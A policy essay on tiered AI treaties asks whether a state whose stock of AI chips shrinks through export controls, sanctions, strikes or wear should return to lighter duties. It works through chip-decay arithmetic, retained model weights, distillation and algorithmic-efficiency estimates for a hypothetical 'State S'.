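# Should a State Whose Computing Power Shrinks Return to Lighter Duties under an AI Treaty?

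## Obligation tiers and what a ratchet does

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) could place the same duties on every member state, or it could sort members into tiers and place heavier duties on some tiers than on others. States that meet the same criteria would belong to the same tier and carry the same duties. The obvious criterion for AI is computing power, or *compute*, because building the most capable systems takes enormous amounts of it. A state whose compute grew past a set threshold would then graduate, meaning it would move into a tier with heavier duties or less support.

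A state's compute can also shrink. Suppliers may stop selling it chips, sanctions may cut it off from finance and spare parts, or the market that paid for its data centres may collapse. The treaty then needs a rule on whether the state keeps its heavy duties for good or can move back to a tier with lighter ones, which is called a downgrade. A rule that allows graduation but forbids downgrades is a one-way rule, or ratchet.

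No AI treaty that sorts states into tiers is in force, so how a downgrade should work is a design question. Evidence exists for parts of it, such as how fast chips wear out or how countries behave when lenders and trade bodies reclassify them. Applying that evidence to an AI treaty is argument by analogy.

### Compute, training and weights

People in the field use "compute" for both the hardware and the amount of calculation done with it. The amount is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step by a computer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the compute a task uses to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's performance, in FLOP per second, is then like the car's speed. The counts are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros.

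Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a standard data-centre chip for AI) that would give the same performance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion operations per second. One H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

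Training produces a model by processing a huge body of data and adjusting the numbers inside the model, called weights, to reduce its errors. It usually runs on one large cluster of chips for a limited period. The weights and some code make up the working model, so whoever copies the weights has the model, and the weights can outlast the chips that produced them. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. One answer takes far less compute than training, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can eventually use more compute on inference than it used on training. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time.

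Lawmakers like compute as a trigger for duties because it roughly tracks how capable a model will be, and because developers can estimate it before training and inspectors can check it afterwards. Its weakness is that algorithmic efficiency improves, so developers need less compute over time to reach a given level of performance. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. Models trained just below a fixed FLOP threshold therefore become more capable every year, and a state that lost half its chips over twelve months could still train a model as good as its last one if it kept up with new methods.

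### The duties, and why they might differ between states

The first argument for unequal duties is that states hold very unequal amounts of computing hardware. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that the United States controls about 75% of global AI compute. Time spent inspecting countries with a few dozen chips is time not spent inspecting places where a dangerous model could be built. The second argument is political. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, notes that 118 countries belong to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. He expects most states to reject a binding regime that looks like an attempt by the leading states to stop others from catching up. Lighter duties, or help with access to compute, would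 be a way to bring them in.

Existing drafts give a fair idea of what the duties could be. A chip register is a list of chips that a state files with an international body. In Scher and colleagues' draft, it gives the location, type and quantity of the chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers where available. The state updates it at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspection lets foreign teams enter the data centres. The same draft suggests that they should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Limits on training runs cap the FLOP that a developer may use to train one model.

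Two further duties concern models and events more than hardware. The first is security of weights, which means protecting the model files against theft. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would have auditors check developers' information security as well as their models. The second is incident reporting, in which a state tells others when something has gone wrong. Stauffacher wants voluntary common formats for these reports. Washington and Beijing discussed an emergency mechanism for them in September 2026, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Trump administration calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence".

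If a state lost its chips, these duties would shrink at different rates. An empty data centre has nothing to inspect or register, but the state still needs to guard the weights of a model trained there.

### What current proposals do instead

Governments have so far signed nothing close to a tiered AI treaty. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, opened for signature a framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which legal scholars count as the first binding international treaty on AI. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members, and by September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported from Hungary. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on secure AI supply chains that contains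 nothing about tiers. The same month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after their talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

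Scher and colleagues have proposed stricter rules to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until it is safe to do so. Their draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an older model above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need an advance report and written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, while runs below 10^22 are unrestricted. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents has to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to go undeclared cannot practically train a forbidden model. MIRI's treaty text on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has the same training thresholds, but its approval procedure is more lenient, since 30 days without a reply from the inspecting agency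 count as approval unless the agency extends the period.

All of this binds "each Party" alike. The draft does treat some states differently, but not according to how much compute they hold. The United States and China alone make up the initial executive council, each with a veto, and states that stay outside the treaty lose access to AI chips. Size matters only in an optional timetable, under which states declare data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty.

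Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty with one compute threshold. Developers above it would face audits of their models, security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. They also collect the thresholds from earlier proposals, which vary widely.

| Proposal or law | Threshold (training FLOP) | What applies above it |
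|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | International regulation |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 and 10^24 | Monitoring and approval, then a ban |
| Bilge | 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^25 | Only a joint international laboratory may train, then a ban |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | International regulation |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | International regulation |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Status of a model with systemic risk |
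| Biden executive order, since revoked | 10^26 | Reporting to the government |
| Stauffacher | 10^26 to 10^27, plus demonstrated capability | Binding core of duties |

Several of these have two steps, but the steps sort models rather than states, so they are not tiers of obligation for states. A state with one large model and a hundred small ones has models on both steps.

None of these proposals sorts states by the compute they hold, though one that does may well exist in a fast-growing literature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which places international compute proposals "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", lists what may be the closest, a Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield models on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty gives different duties to states with nuclear weapons and states without them. A chip agreement modeled on it could also set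 different duties for different groups of states, but it would not have to.

Stauffacher gives a reason not to sort states into tiers at all. He argues that safety rules should depend on what a system can do, regardless of who built it, because rivals can negotiate only duties that "apply identically" to American, Chinese and European models. His precedent is banking after 2008, when regulators set shared standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the global system and left other banks to national rules. This design also removes much of the downgrade problem. If duties attach to clusters and training runs, a state that no longer has large clusters or runs large training jobs has nothing to declare, and nobody needs to reclassify it.

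I find... 

(Please cut the two stray words above; the section continues here.)

Some duties, though, apply to the state as a whole rather than to any cluster. These include maintaining a permanent inspectorate, warning other governments and contributing to the treaty's budget, as well as any promise of support for states with little compute. Once negotiators grade these duties by compute, they have created tiers and need a rule for states whose compute shrinks.

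The closest discussion concerns loosening an agreement for all parties at once. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when signatories should raise a shared cap on training compute, and remarks that the mechanism to weaken or end such an agreement "has received little attention". He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. A downgrade, by contrast, moves one state to a lower tier and leaves the cap and the tiers unchanged.

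### Three rules for the way down

The three rules below treat graduation identically and differ only once a state's compute falls.

Under the one-way rule, a state can move up to heavier duties but never back down to lighter ones. The main reason is that model weights and skilled people may remain after the chips have gone, so a smaller chip count is poor evidence that the danger has shrunk.

Automatic return moves a state to a lower tier as soon as it no longer meets the criteria of its current one. Its main justification is that duties should last only as long as the facts that gave rise to them.

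A conditional downgrade lets a state move to a lighter tier only after it meets set conditions, and it may leave some of the heavier tier's duties, called residual duties, in place. The main reason for this rule is that it can lift duties that the state's losses have made pointless while keeping those that still guard against a risk.

A treaty without a downgrade clause amounts to a one-way rule, because general treaty law offers little relief. Under the article of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that Finke quotes, a state may leave a treaty over a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the remaining duties. A state that had lost its chips would struggle to meet the first condition, since parties that agree to rank states by compute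 presumably expect compute to change. It might use a withdrawal clause instead, but that would end its light duties as well as its heavy ones.

### State S

Suppose the heaviest tier of a treaty begins at 100,000 H100-equivalents. State S has 150,000, and its developers have trained a frontier model with one trillion parameters, treated here as one trillion weights. State S has therefore graduated and carries all the heavy duties.

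Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use in their arithmetic for sixteen chips, State S would reach 10^24 FLOP in under two hours, 10^26 in about eight days and 10^27 in about eleven weeks if all 150,000 chips worked on a single run. It could cross every threshold in the table above.

The line at 100,000 chips is arbitrary, but it has some basis in what outsiders can detect. Scher and colleagues consider data centres above that size hard to hide because of their footprint and power draw. They think intelligence services could probably also find sites of around 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect sites below 100 to be very difficult to find. But these figures are for single sites, while the tier is based on a national total. If State S spread its chips over 150 sites of 1,000 each, outsiders might not be able to confirm whether it was above the line.

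Then State S's chip imports stop. It still has 150,000 H100-equivalents, and no rule about returning to lighter duties would take effect until it has lost a third of them. When that happens depends on how the treaty counts chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, broken and surplus chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so even broken chips in a warehouse would help keep State S in the heaviest tier.

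## How a state's compute shrinks

How soon State S loses a third of its chips depends on the cause, because export controls, sanctions and a market collapse affect its stock differently.

### Controls, sanctions and bankruptcies

An export control bars companies from selling certain goods to certain buyers without a licence. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research institute Epoch AI. These rules did not disable chips that Chinese companies already had. A state that faces only export controls therefore keeps all its chips at first and loses them only as they wear out.

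Controls make repairs harder. Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and it is unclear how well other engineers could fix them. Washington's 2016 restrictions on Angstrem, a Russian electronics maker, similarly made its equipment harder to service (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

Sanctions usually cover much more than one product. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped supplying its Russian partners almost at once. Foreign cloud providers and equipment makers also left. In Computer Weekly's *In conflict*, Oleg Kim of the Russian IT company Axoft blames their departure for a serious shortage of compute. Customers who had rented from those cloud providers lost that compute immediately, while those who owned servers kept theirs until the servers broke. Russian officials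 say at least 100,000 IT specialists also went abroad in 2022 and have not come back, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima carried.

A market collapse can shrink a state's computing power by bankrupting the companies that own its chips. Companies sometimes pledge AI data centres as collateral for loans, so an owner's bankruptcy can leave its lenders with thousands of chips they have no use for. The lenders might switch the chips off to save electricity or sell them. The national stock stays the same if the buyer is in the same country, but a whole data centre's worth of chips could leave in one sale if the buyer is abroad. The loss could be faster than under export controls and easier to reverse, because idle chips still work and the state's companies are still free to buy more when prices recover. These are inferences from how bankruptcies generally work, since no national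 AI industry seems to have collapsed in this way yet.

### China's share and China's stock

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any of the largest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Their share had fallen over time, while the share of the five biggest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71%, by Epoch AI's count.

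The number of chips in China went up over the same period. Smuggling added about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimates. The total of roughly 660,000 is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Legal supply continued, but shifted from Nvidia towards Huawei. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. These figures come from the research firm IDC, which expects total shipments to grow by 19% in 2026 (Reuters, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, The Standard, 2026). Even with Nvidia shipping fewer chips, China's stock kept growing, though more slowly.

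*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China counted 788 exaFLOP per second of national AI capacity in June 2025 (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations) and that IDC projected 2,782 by 2028. China's share of world AI compute could still keep falling even if its capacity grows, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory.

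*Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It projects that with looser controls, the American lead would peak at seven times in 2027 and shrink to three or five times by 2030. With strict enforcement, the lead would reach twelve times in 2027 and between five and seventeen times by 2030, depending mostly on how many chips China can make itself. These are ratios, so China's compute could grow every year even if the American lead reached seventeen times.

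A treaty would have to choose whether to place states in tiers by their share of world compute or by a fixed number of chips. Suppose it used shares, and State S kept all 150,000 of its H100-equivalents while the world total doubled. Its share would halve, and it might qualify for lighter duties even though it could train exactly the same models as before. A fixed number, like the line at 100,000, avoids this problem, but more and more states will cross it as the world's stock grows.

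### Russia after 2022

Russia comes closer to a real fall in computing power, though the evidence is patchy and several sources have a stake in the matter. New chips were still arriving three years after the invasion. CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026) reports an estimate by a manager at the server maker Yadro that Russian customers spent about 60 billion roubles on AI servers in 2025, although a competitor put the market at 30 to 40 billion. All of these servers ran on foreign processors. The supply route had changed, with China and Hong Kong's share of Russia's imports of processors and other advanced parts rising from about 22% in 2021 to 92% later.

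That supply may have shrunk sharply in 2026. Shipments of AI servers through parallel imports, meaning imports without the manufacturer's permission, fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and the wait grew from two months to six, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). CNews got the figures through Oberon, a supplier looking for other ways to sell hardware to the same customers. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service makes nearly the same claim in LB.ua's *Розвідка* (2026), but Ukraine is a party to the war and may be relying on the same numbers. The figures for 2025 and 2026 don't necessarily conflict, because parallel imports of finished servers are only one channel, and Russian companies also build their own servers around foreign chips.

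There is less evidence about the machines already running. In April 2026 the same intelligence service said that worn-out equipment affected about 20% of Russia's commercial data centres (UNN, *Collapse is imminent*). It listed batteries, diesel generators and cooling systems that were 10 to 15 years old and for which Chinese and Russian substitutes do not always fit. None of these parts is an AI chip, but AI chips cannot run without power and cooling.

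The clearest loss came from drone strikes rather than controls, sanctions or markets. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* reports that in October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex data centres, another belonging to the social media company VK, and a Sberbank site still under construction. Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* cites a Kommersant report that attacks on Yandex and Sberbank sites knocked out 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, with repairs taking up to six months. This 11% covers ordinary computing as well as AI, and much of it should come back, although sanctions make damaged equipment harder to replace.

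Limited money and electricity have also held back new construction. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that Russian companies suspended 38 data-centre projects worth about 168.6 billion roubles over three years. The suspensions reduced the country's future compute but did not affect machines already installed.

No state is publicly known to have lost a large part of its AI compute in absolute terms. China's stock has grown. Russia's may have started to shrink, but there is no good count of its AI chips to show by how much. Any rule for moving a state to lighter duties would therefore have to rest on a calculation of how fast a stock cut off from new chips would decay.

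### How long chips last

The notes to MIRI's treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website put the lifecycle of AI chips at "typically only a few years". The notes use this to justify stricter controls on chipmaking equipment than on chips, since a factory can keep producing chips for many years. They do not specify whether the chips break after a few years or whether their owners replace them with better ones. The difference is very large for a state with no new supply of chips.

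In 2025 and 2026, investors and data-centre owners disagreed about the useful life of AI chips, meaning the number of years over which a company should spread their cost in its accounts. The answer depends on when a chip stops earning enough to justify its electricity and floor space. A company that can buy newer chips may reach that point while its old ones still work. A state that cannot buy newer chips has a strong reason to keep the old ones running, so a depreciation period of a few years probably underestimates how long its stock would last.

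Failure rates in large clusters would be better evidence, but they can also mislead. A training run uses thousands of chips, and a fault in one can interrupt the whole run. Engineers can often restart the chip or swap a part, so a count of interruptions overstates how many chips are permanently lost. But it could understate the loss in a sanctioned state, where engineers have no replacement parts. They would probably strip some broken servers to repair others, which would slow the decline for a while.

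The best-known count of China's compute, by ChinaTalk, adds up the chips that China bought, made, smuggled or could rent, including A100 chips bought between 2020 and 2022. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the total includes burnt-out chips. If treaty officials counted this way, a state that received no new chips would keep the same official stock even as its chips failed.

### State S without new chips

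Let C0 be the stock on the day supply stops and d the fraction of working chips that drops out each year. After t years without new supply the stock is

C(t) = C0 × (1 − d)^t

With C0 = 150,000 and d = 10%, State S has 135,000 H100-equivalents after one year, 121,500 after two and 109,350 after three. After four years it has 98,415, which is only 1,585 below the 100,000 threshold, so a 2% overcount by inspectors could put the state in the wrong tier.

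The 10% is a round number. If every chip has the same chance d of dropping out each year, chips last 1/d years on average, so 10% implies an average life of ten years. Reading MIRI's "a few years" as three gives a much faster loss of one third a year. The loss is slower, at one fifteenth or 6.7% a year, if the chips outlast their power and cooling equipment and the stock declines only as that equipment fails, at an average age of 15 years (the upper end of the Ukrainian figures). Both rates are best read as rough outer bounds, since neither is a measurement of chip failures.

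| Years without new chips | Loss of 6.7% a year | Loss of 10% a year | Loss of 33.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 | 140,000 | 135,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 130,667 | 121,500 | 66,667 |
| 3 | 121,956 | 109,350 | 44,444 |
| 4 | 113,825 | 98,415 | 29,630 |
| 5 | 106,237 | 88,574 | 19,753 |
| 6 | 99,154 | 79,716 | 13,169 |

State S reaches the line after one year at the fastest rate and after almost six years at the slowest. If an attack disabled 11% of its chips at the start, as Russia lost 11% of its data-centre capacity, and State S could not repair them, it would begin with 133,500 chips. At the 10% rate, it would have 97,322 after three years and so reach the line a year earlier than without the attack.

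The formula also assumes that no new chips get in, which is hard to believe given the Chinese case. If State S obtains I new H100-equivalents each year, its stock moves towards I/d, the level at which new chips exactly replace those that fail. At a 10% loss rate, 10,000 a year would keep the stock from ever falling below 100,000. Smugglers brought about 16 times that yearly amount into China in 2024, on Epoch AI's central estimate. Under an automatic return rule, State S might then keep its heavy duties permanently because of chips it was not supposed to have.

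These are counts of hardware only, and gains in algorithmic efficiency could offset some or all of the loss.

### Owned, hosted or rented

A treaty could measure a state's compute in at least three ways. It could count the chips that the state's companies own, the chips on the state's territory, or the chips that its companies can use, wherever those chips are.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts compute by owner, so it credits rented compute to the cloud company, regardless of where the chips are. Under this method, a machine can shift from one country's total to another's without being moved. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that Nebius, Arkady Volozh's Dutch company, put its first supercomputer in a converted data centre near Helsinki once used by Yandex, the Russian company he co-founded. The international ranking of supercomputers credits the machine to the Netherlands, although it stands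 in Finland.

The case for counting computing power by location is that a government can take over the computers on its soil. In November 2026 Vladimir Putin ordered privately run data centres in Russia to set aside 10% of their capacity, which the state can claim within 24 hours, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). Location is also the easiest thing for inspectors to check, and Scher and colleagues' chip register records it.

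Counting compute by who uses it gives the largest figure for China. Using Epoch AI's data, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) traces 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or about 5.5%, to Chinese owners. Adding smuggled chips brings China to almost 9%. ChinaTalk arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14% of the world total, because it also counts roughly a million that Chinese firms rent abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the work Chinese models have to do, also comes to 2.8 million, though its author admits that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The rented part is the least certain, because none of the four major American cloud providers would tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese companies.

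A state can also lose rented compute faster than chips wear out. Chinese firms could rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore that they were not allowed to buy, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The US Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), then issued a rule against this practice. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know gives companies from China and other listed countries access to more than a set amount of compute. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country, and that a data centre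 may also need permission to start serving such customers with chips it already has. Operators already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chip purchases.

If the rule cut off all the rented compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese firms would lose about 36% of the compute they can use. That would be the first large absolute fall in any state's AI compute, but an inspector counting chips inside China would see no change.

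Suppose State S has 150,000 chips on its territory. A foreign cloud company owns 30,000 of them and rents them to local customers, and State S's own companies own the rest. Local developers also rent a constant 40,000 chips abroad. If the chips on its territory decline by 10% a year, the number owned by State S's companies falls below 100,000 after two years, and the total on its territory does so after four. The number its developers can use stays above 100,000 until the ninth year.

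## What a state keeps after its compute shrinks

If State S loses 10% of its chips a year, it has 98,415 H100-equivalents left four years after its imports stopped, just under the threshold for its tier. But it keeps the trillion-weight model that put it in that tier. Weights don't wear out, so its developers can still run the model. They have also had four years to read research published abroad, so they can probably get more out of each remaining chip than before.

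### Weights and the chips that run them

At one byte per weight, the model fills about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running it takes more hardware, because the weights have to be in the fast memory attached to the chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640 gigabytes, too little for the whole model. Two servers can hold it, with 280 gigabytes left over for the text the model is working on. Eight H200s, the H100's successor, have 1,128 gigabytes, so one server with these chips is just enough. Developers can also round each weight to half a byte, which halves the file with some loss of quality, and the model then fits on eight H100s.

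Scher and colleagues would let a state keep clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, or two servers, undeclared. That limit makes forbidden training impractical, but it does much less to stop a state that already has a frontier model's weights and only wants to run them.

Losing chips does reduce the number of copies that State S can run at once. At 16 chips per copy, it could run 9,375 copies on the day its imports stopped and can run 6,150 four years later. Each copy can answer many people at a time, so 6,150 copies still provide a large service. If the stock fell to 1,000 chips, it could run 62 copies.

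Whether running fewer copies matters depends on the harm. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several misuses that grow with the compute available for inference, including cyberattacks that run many instances in parallel and disinformation tailored to each reader. A state with 62 copies could do far less of this than a state with 9,375. A shrinking state would also have to ration benefits such as tutoring or medical advice. But someone who wants help with one hard step in building a weapon needs only one copy for a few hours, which State S can still run.

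Compute can also improve a model's answers. A user can, for instance, put the same question to a model many times and keep the best result. Reasoning models use extra compute by design, working through a problem at length before they answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to such models improved performance about as much as ten times more training compute would have, though each answer takes much more compute to produce. So a state with few chips faces a trade-off between running many copies with little compute each and running a few at full strength.

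### Retraining and distilling an old model

State S can also improve the model it has. After pre-training, the main training run, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. They also teach it to use tools and find better ways to prompt it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts the gain from such methods at the equivalent of 5 to 30 times more training compute, and most of them take far less compute than pre-training.

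At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, with every chip fully busy on one job, State S's remaining 98,415 chips would reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of an older model in 17 minutes. A state with 1,000 chips would need 28 hours, and one with 16 chips would need 73 days. Real training runs use only part of a chip's theoretical speed, so actual times would be longer, but State S would still reach the limit quickly. Enforcing the limit would therefore require inspection, because the shortage of chips alone would not prevent a violation.

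Inspectors would also need to know which compute to count. Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, but the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Under the narrower method, State S could improve its old model every month without adding to its official total.

Distillation is another way to reuse an old model. Developers have the large model produce a lot of text and then train a smaller one to imitate it. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of running a model at two FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the cost of training at six. Suppose State S wants a model with 10 billion weights and trains it on 100 billion tokens that its old model writes:

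- writing the text costs 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP
- training the small model costs 10^11 × 6 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP

Producing the text takes nearly all the compute. A state with 1,000 chips could do the whole job in about two and a half days at full speed, though chips rarely come close to full speed when they generate text. Models that use only some of their weights for each token would need less compute. The small model would be weaker than the original, but at one byte per weight it would fill 10 gigabytes and run on a good gaming computer. The ceiling of 62 copies would then no longer apply, because a treaty is unlikely to count gaming computers.

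### How fast training methods improve

The larger change concerns new models, because State S gains from rising algorithmic efficiency even as its chips fail.

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that efficiency improved by a factor of 2.83 a year, or roughly 22,000 over the whole period. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, compares this figure with two similar ones. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about four times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about three times a year from falling prices.

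A newer method gives a higher and much less certain number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. Each model received a single capability score C, which they related to its training compute F by

C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gets from more compute, and b captures the rest, which is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, Meta's model family, because models in one generation share methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with about six times less compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

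The estimate of six has a range of 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold gain per year, while Llama 3.1 alone implies a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to drop it.

The highest estimate is for catch-up, meaning how fast the training compute needed to reach a level falls once somebody else has reached it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts this at 16 to 60 times a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. It draws a line through the models that needed the least training compute for their level at the time, and it includes gains from fine-tuning and similar methods, which the 2024 study mostly left out. Catch-up is close to State S's situation, since a state that has fallen behind mainly wants to repeat what others have done. But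 one reader, commenting on the paper on the forum LessWrong, accepted rates of 16 to 26 as a measure of how fast the compute needed for a given benchmark score falls and still thought they overstated real progress. A developer can train a model to do well on benchmarks without making it equally good at other things.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the evidence points to a severalfold gain each year, possibly tenfold or more, but notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

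### What better methods do for State S

Let g be the yearly gain in efficiency and d the share of chips lost each year, as before. After t years, the useful training that State S can do, compared with the day its supply stopped, is

U(t) = (g × (1 − d))^t

U grows whenever g is larger than 1/(1 − d). If 10% of the chips fail each year, any annual gain above 1.11 times is enough. Even if a third fail each year, the break-even gain is only 1.5 times, and almost every published estimate is higher than that. With g = 3 and d = 10%, State S can do 2.7^4, or about 53, times as much useful training after four years as at the start, provided it keeps up with the methods.

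| Yearly gain in efficiency | Useful training after four years, 10% of chips lost a year | The same, 33.3% lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 0.66 times | 0.20 times |
| 2.1 | 13 times | 3.8 times |
| 3 | 53 times | 16 times |
| 6 | 850 times | 256 times |
| 16 | 43,000 times | 13,000 times |

The last row shows the risk of extrapolating a short trend. If catch-up continued at 16 times a year for four years, a cluster of 16 chips could reproduce in a little over a day a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train. Nothing in two years of data supports that. The middle rows are more plausible, and under them State S would still be far more capable than it was when it entered the heavy tier.

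Gundlach and colleagues give the best reason to doubt even the 53. They trained small language models and swapped one component at a time to see how much compute each innovation saved. The components that developers adopted after 2017 gave modest gains, most under a factor of two. Combined with the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, they cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

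The savings grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the size of training runs in 2023 and estimated a saving of 352 times. They also estimated that 88% of the progress between 2012 and 2023 (measured on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes whose benefits grow with a developer's compute, so small developers gained far less than large ones.

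That would hurt a state that had lost nearly all its compute, but State S's 98,415 chips could still complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 12 days at full speed. The three-times rate is therefore reasonable for State S, though not for a state with 50 chips. The largest model in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, so the 352 figure is a long extrapolation. Ho and colleagues also suspect that efficiency gains depend on scale, but they lacked the data to test this.

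Gundlach and colleagues also found that the rate of progress depends on the model one starts from. They projected that modern models trained on increasing compute would appear to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with the LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer. An efficiency trend that starts in 2012 includes the switch to transformers, which State S had already made when its imports stopped and cannot repeat.

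### Measured against the past or against the frontier

While State S was losing chips, developers in other countries were buying more. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At fivefold a year, the frontier run grows 625-fold over four years. State S keeps 65.6% of its chips over that time, so its hardware falls about 950-fold relative to the frontier, or about 390-fold if the frontier run grows fourfold a year. Either figure could be too high for the coming years, because chip supply, cost and electricity may slow the growth.

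When its imports stopped, State S could have completed a frontier training run of 10^26 FLOP in eight days. Four years later, a frontier run would take 6.25 × 10^28 FLOP, and State S would need about 20 years to complete it. Better methods don't close this gap, because the leading developers use them too.

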